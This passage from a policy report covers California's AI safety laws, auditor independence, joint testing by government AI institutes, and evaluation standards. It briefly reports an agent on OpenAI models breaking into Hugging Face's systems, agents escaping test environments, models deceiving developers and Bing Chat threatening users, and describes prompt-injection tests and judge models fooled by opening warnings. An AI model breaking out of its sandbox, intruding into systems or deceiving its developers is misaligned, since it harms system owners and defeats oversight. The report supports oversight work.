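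The study also does not measure whether any citation changed a regulator's mind, since many of the consultations have not led to a regulation. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. However, Tran and colleagues report an analysis by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments to reject them, especially comments from well-resourced groups. In Love's view, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

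The remaining third is an upper limit on the influence of those comments, because an agency may have planned a change before it read the comment it cites. The rules Love studied come from all areas of federal regulation, and the share for AI could be higher or lower.

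## California: from an expert report to legislation

California offers a clearer example of expert advice changing policy text than federal rulemaking, where agencies that cite a public comment usually leave the binding text of the rule unchanged. California's governor commissioned a report on frontier AI, a state senator rewrote a bill to match it, and committee papers show some of what lawmakers later removed.

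### From a veto to a law in one year

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire an independent auditor every year. Newsom wrote that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). He also asked the state's AI researchers to recommend guardrails, according to Pasadena Now's *Newsom’s New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025).

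The working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June. CETF (2026), a Californian non-profit, lists the report's authors as Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is, both reviewed the draft.

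Under the report's approach, known as "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

Wiener's office then changed a new bill, SB 53, to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection linked one amendment directly to the working group's advice on third-party assessment. The amendment would have required developers to undergo yearly audits from 2030, leaving the small auditing industry time to grow. Newsom signed SB 53 without the audit requirement on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

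### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

The left column below draws on two summaries of the working group's advice, Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* and Local News Matters' *Newsom’s AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025).

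| Working group's advice | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and the results of tests before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Adopted |
| Disclose how companies acquire training data, and the effects of models in use | No such duty, though another Californian law covers training data | Left out |
| Developers must report incidents, and users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent; the public may also report | Adopted, with a narrow definition of "incident" |
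| Independent assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Weakened |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees but not contractors | Mostly adopted |
| Base thresholds on several factors and keep them easy to update | Compute and revenue only, which the legislature must amend | Weakened |

Lawmakers made some of the late changes to address opponents' concerns, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that September. A California Legislature analysis lists several of the changes: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the same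 developer could be fined 3% or more.

The change to the thresholds may matter more in the long run. In July 2025 the bill still allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology only recommends updates each year, based on technological developments and international standards (Governor of California, 2025). This gives California a fixed schedule for reviewing the evidence, which many other AI rules lack, but the legislature doesn't have to act on the recommendations.

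### What the law does with standards

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. SB 53 does not name a standard or require anyone to adopt one. Unlike European law on harmonised standards, it also does not presume that a company following a standard has complied.

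One advantage of this wording is that the legislature won't need to amend the law to cover new standards. If ISO publishes a good test method next year, Californian developers will have to explain how they deal with it when they next review their frameworks.

For many frontier risks, however, developers have no national or international standard to incorporate. For example, none specifies how to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, or how much help is too much. That leaves industry consensus, which for frontier models means the practice of a handful of companies. A developer can therefore satisfy the clause by describing what it and its competitors already do.

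SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to follow a standard, the attorney general can enforce that promise. This makes published commitments more trustworthy, but gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### How much evidence does a rule need?

SB 53 was a response to a veto in which the governor demanded evidence, and researchers disagree about whether such demands are reasonable. Casper and colleagues object to requiring a high standard of evidence for every kind of rule, because the existing evidence is biased towards certain risks.

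One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Another source of bias is that some harms are hard to measure. A model trained not to insult a group of people may still associate the group with bad qualities in ways that simple tests miss.

Unprecedented accidents are a further problem. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that its record lulled engineers into neglecting warnings. Nine flights are weak evidence of safety. Even if a shuttle had a 28% chance of failing on each flight, it would complete nine in a row about 5% of the time:

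0.72^9 ≈ 0.05

The engineers in this example also failed to act on warnings they had, so more evidence would not necessarily have helped.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how developers go about their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, because that rule would produce the missing evidence. Unless companies are required to document risks, they have an incentive not to, because a plaintiff's lawyer could later use the documents in court.

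Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to SB 1047's emphasis on hypothetical risks. The similarity is a reason to examine who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. Tobacco's critics already had studies of smokers with cancer, while there was no known case of an AI model causing a catastrophe.

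Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made the main academic case for requiring stronger evidence in a 2024 article. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, who also co-led California's working group. The five should have disclosed their ties, though the ties do not refute the article's argument.

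In a later article, published in Science in 2025, Bommasani and co-authors wrote that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Casper and colleagues hold a similar position, and both groups favour incident reporting. The remaining dispute is about when the evidence is strong enough for rules that restrict what companies can build or release.

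*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that researchers generate evidence and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it, but there is no established process for telling governments what AI scientists agree on. It proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should run one. This could give laws like SB 53 something better to refer to than industry consensus.

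### Do the objections apply to SB 53?

SB 53 mostly avoids locking in early mistakes, which critics of early regulation fear. It does not prescribe test methods, and companies can revise their frameworks as they learn. The exception is the compute threshold, since training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so those states may have copied this weakness.

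The burden on developers is light. The largest had already publicly committed to risk assessments, and small companies are exempt from the heaviest requirements. Casper and colleagues even call the burden of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That conclusion is premature, because writing reports for the state may take time from people who would otherwise be testing models.

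Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should not create new rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from very advanced AI. These are serious objections to a ban or a liability rule based on such an estimate, but weak ones against SB 53, which does not rely on an official estimate of the risk and requires developers to disclose their own assessments.

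Opponents also warned that reporting duties would lead to stricter rules. By November 2026, little more than a year after SB 53 was signed, California's governor was promoting mandatory standards and a power to shut models down. Casper and colleagues had answered that if disclosure leads to regulation, it will be because the information persuaded people. That is fair in principle, but little of what persuaded Californians seems to have come from disclosures under SB 53.

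SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the known damage was to computers, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. The public learned of the break-in because the companies disclosed it. In September 2026, Newsom asked experts whether to widen the definition to include such attacks, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

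Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, according to Sidley's *SB 53*. The exemption is reasonable because a report may describe a weakness that attackers could use, but it prevents researchers from checking or building on most of the evidence. The law, which was meant to ease the evidence dilemma, may also have missed the most informative events of its first year.

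### Two laws for a new profession

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, SB 813, said it codified a primary recommendation of the governor's panel (Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The recommendation was independent assessment, which lawmakers had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier.

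SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, but they have some incentive to, because an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from an AI system.

The law does not contain audit standards. Organisations applying for designation propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether they are qualified. Two designated organisations could therefore test the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions. An earlier version of the law would have created a state standards commission and an "advanced safety standard" for audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead requires the agency to consider existing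 standards and to convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The other law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Once the registry is running, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a financial interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Earlier versions of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The official summary of the final law mentions a bar only during the audit.

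The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber was right about that, but the legislature gave the agency until 2029 to open the registry, a year after the deadline for SB 813's criteria, so the agency should have criteria for judging auditors by then.

Later in September Newsom issued an order bringing both dates forward. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

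### "We want them to let us back in"

Evaluators worry about their own independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors face "soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators who want companies to "let us back in".

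SB 813 forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, but allows the company being assessed to pay for the audit at market rates. The company can still choose a different auditor next time if it dislikes the result. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the credit rating they wanted. The problem may be worse in AI, because a rating agency could at least read a borrower's published accounts, whereas an evaluator cannot see training data or unreleased models without the developer's cooperation.

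Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then be less likely to lose income over a critical report, though companies would still control access to their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes adding accreditation. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for evaluators to have full editorial control and for companies to admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff.

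OpenAI has since given four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) what it calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Their reports could be far better informed than earlier outside tests. But OpenAI chose the four and can presumably decide whether to continue their access.

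Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. The danger is greater when there are no agreed audit standards, since nobody can say what the minimum should be.

### The November 2026 recommendations

In his September order, Newsom also asked for advice on stronger laws. The Government Operations Agency completed its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by the 16 November deadline. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

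The report would restore much of what lawmakers had removed from SB 53, and goes well beyond it:

| | SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Independent testing | Optional | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Also contractors and former employees |
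| Emergency shutdown | No power | The state may order one immediately |
| AI that designs its own successors | No limit | The state may cap it |

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Nobody fills this intermediary role under SB 53. UA.News also suggests that officials might assign evaluators to companies, which would address the "soft pressure" more directly than a ban on conditional fees.

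These recommendations revive the dispute over evidence and make it harder to settle. Mandatory testing is still process regulation, but a shutdown order or a cap on AI-led research is substantive, so even by the reasoning of Casper and colleagues, doubts about the evidence could justify delay. The case for a shutdown power is stronger than it was in 2024, because agents have since broken out of test environments. The proposal also limits the harm from mistakes by requiring officials to have compelling evidence of an imminent threat and to use the least restrictive measure that works, and by letting developers challenge the order in court. There is much less evidence for any particular cap. The agency recommends giving the state the authority to set one, so someone would still have to choose the level.

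Nelson was among the 17 authors who argued in 2024 that highly committal policy should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Advising on the new report is consistent with that position if the incidents of 2026 met the standard. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed the November report on its behalf. California draws its experts from a small group, as the EU did for its code, and some of them later work for companies the rules cover.

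None of the recommendations is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that limits on AI systems that develop their successors must be in place within nine months. A California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs it, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers can avoid the wait with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both.

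## Government AI institutes and the making of shared test methods

California's designated auditors will be able to propose their own test methods, but even testers who use the same test can get different results. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public set of school maths problems. The Americans scored it at 96.4% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams then shared code and transcripts, and traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

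Under a standard with a pass mark of 95%, this model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the United States. The British score was 94.8% with a margin of error of 0.6 points, so the true value could be on either side of the pass mark. A standard that sets a pass mark therefore needs a repeatable test, with instructions complete enough for a second laboratory to get nearly the same score.

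### Why governments set up testing institutes

Kristina Fort, a policy researcher, argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) that AI safety institutes are well placed to help write standards. The institutes employ technical experts inside government, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together a country's companies and researchers. They can also publish their methods free of charge because they don't rely on royalties from selling standards, as ISO and IEC partly do.

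The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on models that are likely to match or surpass the best available. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to such tests by both the British institute and its American counterpart. The two institutes had already tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and NIST describes their tests as "separate but complementary". Running separate tests let the institutes examine more between them, but it could not show whether two institutes would give the same model the same score.

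In April 2026 the British institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

The British institute can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and it can't fine a company for what it finds. This probably makes companies more willing to give it access, but they can also refuse. In a letter published in September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. News organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that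 the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume such arrangements are permanent.

### A network of ten and its software

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The United States was its first chair, according to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*. In December 2025 the same members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations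 driven forward* announced.

Members can share software as well as advice. The British institute wrote Inspect, an open-source program that puts test questions to a model, gives agents their tools, handles errors and keeps logs. It includes many public benchmarks. Singapore uses a similar toolkit called Moonshot. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends such programs because they reduce coding errors and make results easier to replicate. A second team can rerun the same code instead of rebuilding a test from a written description. However, a fault in Inspect could mislead several institutes at once, and their matching results would then look like confirmation.

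### Three joint exercises

The network has published the results of three joint exercises, which it used mainly to compare methods rather than to rank models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

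| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | US, UK and Singapore | Every member except the US | Every member except the US |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two as agents for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Tests | Maths, reading and multilingual knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language, and 119 hacking tasks |
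| Languages | Fourteen, in one test | Ten | Nine, for fraud and leaks |

In the first exercise, the teams' maths scores differed because of settings they could correct, but their reading scores differed because they had made different, valid choices about how to prompt the model. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 73.3 with the British team's basic instructions and 77.5 when Singapore added four worked examples. The right prompt depends on the purpose of the test, so a standard has to specify that purpose. Testers who want to know whether a model could help an attacker should use the best prompt they can find, because an attacker would. A plain prompt is a better guide to what an ordinary user will experience.

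In the second exercise, people and a language model acting as a judge both graded the answers. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one tested model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English. The judge's grades differed from the human grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

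The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse the plan.

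Judges did worse still on agents, whose long records of actions are harder to grade than a single answer. On the fraud and leak tasks, one judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both tended to be too lenient. A disagreement rate alone does not reveal how far a score is off. Suppose people pass 46 of 100 runs and the judge disagrees on 20. If it passes 15 runs that people failed and fails 5 that they passed, it reports

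46 + 15 − 5 = 56%

If a judge's disagreements split evenly between too strict and too lenient, its overall result is still the correct 46%, even though one verdict in five is wrong. A tester can't fix this with a standard correction, because the direction of the errors can differ by topic. In Farsi, one judge was mostly too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about leaks.

An agent can also appear safe because it is less capable. Some tasks hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. Both agents resisted these attacks better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that graded the Farsi runs attributed this to the agents being worse at following Farsi instructions and using translated tools. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

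The samples were also small. One agent behaved safely in 57.1% of English tasks and 47.4% of Farsi ones. With 156 tasks in each language, this gap of about 10 points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, if one treats the two sets as independent samples. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

### What changed the hacking scores

For the hacking tests, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two open models the same tasks and varied the settings. The choice of tasks affected the results most. The model labelled E solved about two-thirds of the tasks in one set, Intercode, but only about a tenth in the harder set, Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the allowance of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) from 2.5 million to 5 million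 produced almost no extra successes.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowered Model E's success rate but had little effect on Model F. The list of key findings at the end of the report swaps the two models, so a drafter who read only that list would copy the error.

Some of the failures came from the test itself. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The agents could have found ways around many of these faults, so these percentages do not measure how many failures the faults caused. Broken tasks make a model look less capable than it is, and in a test of dangerous skills that is a worse error than overstating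 its ability.

About half of the Intercode tasks produced both successes and failures over ten attempts. As with prompt injection, a model's score therefore depends a good deal on how testers count repeated attempts.

### Which lessons reached published guidance

The network's members first agreed on general principles. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including clear objectives, reproducible methods and attention to different languages and cultures. In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guidance document, on automated tests of language models. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the kind of organisation that California hopes to designate.

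| Lesson from the joint exercises | Guidance of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Small software settings moved a score by 6 points | Record the model version, provider and settings, and keep full logs |
| Different prompting went with a gap of 9 points | Tune prompts on separate data and document each change |
| Automated judges often disagreed with people | Check judges against human grades on a representative sample |
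| Faulty tasks caused some failures | Read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs |
| Safeguards and judges varied by language | No specific instructions |
| Agents need their own methods | Outside the scope |

The match is close, but it does not prove that the exercises shaped the guidance, whose bibliography lists none of the three. The network built mostly on NIST's draft guidelines for benchmark tests and also drew on the British institute's methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Staff who worked on both may have carried over some lessons. In 2024, for example, the three institutes suggested that teams register their test plans in advance. The 2026 guidance calls this best practice in its glossary but doesn't include it among the steps.

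The most useful rule in the guidance addresses the problem the reading test exposed. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do. Using one prompt for every model is only superficially fair, since it may work well for one model and badly for another.

Tuning prompts creates a new risk, because a team that keeps adjusting them on the same questions will end up with an inflated score. The network therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final test. This costs precision. With 200 questions, a quarter leaves 50. If the model gets 80% of those right, the 95% margin of error is

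1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 11 percentage points

compared with about 5.5 points if the team had reported on all 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large test sets need a smaller share for tuning.

The guidance is far from a standard. The network wrote it as recommendations and did not cover how to interpret results. It also left out the tests that rules on catastrophic risk depend on most: tests of safeguards, of how likely a model is to misbehave, and of how much a model helps a person carry out a task.

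Some of these tests are hard to standardise because publishing them reveals their contents. Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold datasets on biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Withholding them is sensible, but only approved laboratories could then check the results.

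The network plans to cover agents next. Its July announcement mentions coordination with standards bodies but no plan to submit the guidance to one. The guidance could reach companies more directly through the EU's code of practice, if the AI Office endorses the network's work.

### Fort's three models, two years on

In 2024 Fort compared three groupings of countries that could develop safety standards with the institutes' help. Fort rated each on how fast it could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it would have.

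| Grouping | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| The ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

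The network comes closest to the first grouping, though Kenya has joined and Germany and Italy are not members in their own right. It has moved more slowly than Fort hoped. Its first guidance appeared 20 months after its launch, slightly longer than ISO takes to produce its fastest full standards. The drafting probably took less time, since members were still settling the principles in December 2025. The network has set no safety thresholds. Fort had warned that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff before they could set standards.

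The United States once chaired the network but now takes little visible part in its joint tests. It joined only the first of the three exercises, though it remains a member and its centre wrote a paper with the British institute on analysing test logs. It still has considerable influence on the guidance because the network relied heavily on NIST's draft.

Some members have also made bilateral agreements. The UK and Australia agreed in May 2026 to work on evaluation practice, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October the UK and Canada agreed to collaborate on interoperable standards for AI security, according to a government statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Two governments can agree on a text faster than ten can, but other countries have less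 reason to adopt it.

Fort's second grouping, in which American and Chinese institutes would negotiate standards, does not appear to have formed, and China is not in the network. The third, an international committee that already existed, has grown from 39 participating countries to 45. Fort wanted institutes to advise their national delegations to the committee, partly to counterbalance industry, but Roberts and Ziosi found that its links with the institutes were weak. NIST's zero drafts are the clearest attempt so far to give private standards bodies a text to start from.

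### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese and American experts work together on research priorities. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Fort had named as a possible counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The list of contributors included people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, but none from the American centre.

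The contributors sort research into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. They added the fourth this year because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also identify the most urgent work for particular policy problems. For biological and chemical weapons, that work includes studying how much a model increases an attacker's abilities and setting practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. For sexual images of children, they consider the science comparatively mature and say that the main obstacle is getting companies to standardise and adopt the methods.

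This distinction is useful to a standards committee. A committee could start now on rules for filtering abuse images out of training data, but one that tried to set a threshold for biological risk would have to supply much of the missing science itself. The Singapore Consensus also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, requiring companies to use those methods could do more good in the short run than waiting for better ones. Some caution is needed, because it is easier to identify an effective safeguard after an incident than before it.

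The agreement is also easier to reach than agreement on a standard would be. The contributors note that each party gives up little or no competitive advantage by sharing a research agenda. A requirement could delay a product, so companies that endorse the agenda may still fight the requirement. The agenda also does not independently confirm the International AI Safety Report, because two of the report's leaders took part in it, Yoshua Bengio as a member of the steering committee and Stephen Clare as a contributor.

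A companion report covers AI agents and comes closer to a draft standard. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The principles draw on leading developers' accounts of their own practices, which keeps the advice workable, but a standard based on them could endorse whatever those developers already do. The report acknowledges that the evidence varies between principles and is still developing for systems of several agents.

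### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose contributors include Microsoft, built AILuminate, a test that it calls an "assessment standard". The test covers twelve hazards, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. MLCommons defines what counts as an unacceptable answer for each hazard, and writers produce prompts that might provoke one. Software gives the prompts to a model and identifies the unacceptable answers. MLCommons then converts the share of unacceptable answers into a grade, mostly by comparing the model with a set of reference models.

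This takes AILuminate further than most safety research, because it starts with a named harm and ends with a result that a buyer can read. But like other voluntary standards, it has no legal force of its own. A grade based on comparison also can't show by itself that a model's rate of harmful answers is tolerable.

The network's second exercise took 400 of its prompts from AILuminate, which made it a useful outside trial of that benchmark. Vij and colleagues chose AILuminate partly because its design and criteria were well documented. They warned, however, that a benchmark can measure the right thing without covering every topic or unusual case.

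Legal questions were one difficulty. For a prompt about intellectual property involving T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", the Canadian graders pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was no longer a misuse there. Another prompt asked about exploiting patented medical devices in other markets to offer them more cheaply, which might violate patents but has a good purpose. An international benchmark needs local versions of such prompts, which will make results harder to compare between countries.

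Automatic grading is a more general weakness. The network warns that the decision to automate can push testers towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they meant to measure. The second exercise did not use AILuminate's own judge, and the judge it used was misled by warnings at the start of answers. A developer could exploit such a flaw by training its model to add more warnings, which would improve the grade without making the answers safer.

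The second exercise's prompts are in Moonshot's public repository, where anyone can check them but developers can also train models on them. MLCommons hides part of its full prompt set to prevent such training, so outsiders have to trust MLCommons about the hidden prompts.

Even a genuine high score for answering questions is weak evidence about an agent, as the UN panel's advice to test whole systems implies. The highest overall pass rate that Seah and colleagues recorded for an agent in any language was about 57%. They found agents generally less safe than the chat models tested in the second exercise, though the size of the gap means little because the models and tasks differed.

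## ISO standards and the AI companies' safety frameworks

MLCommons, which built AILuminate, has a formal link to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The liaison list on ISO's page for the committee also includes the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. It does not include the network of government institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. Those developers mostly write their own rules in frontier safety frameworks.

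### How SC 42 makes a standard

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017. Its chair, Wael William Diab, and its secretariat are American. According to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the leaders of SC 42's working groups come from countries including Canada, China, Ireland and Japan.

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, of which 45 participate fully and 25 observe. Each body decides its position within its own country. In the UK, the committee described in BSI's *ART/1* does this for both SC 42 and Europe's JTC 21. The full SC 42 committee meets twice a year. The organisers of the April 2026 meeting expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

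Each project moves through a fixed series of stages. The examples come from the list of SC 42 projects that ISO published, as it stood in June 2026:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | New edition of a collection of AI use cases, just approved |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Red teaming |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Guidance on risks in generative AI |
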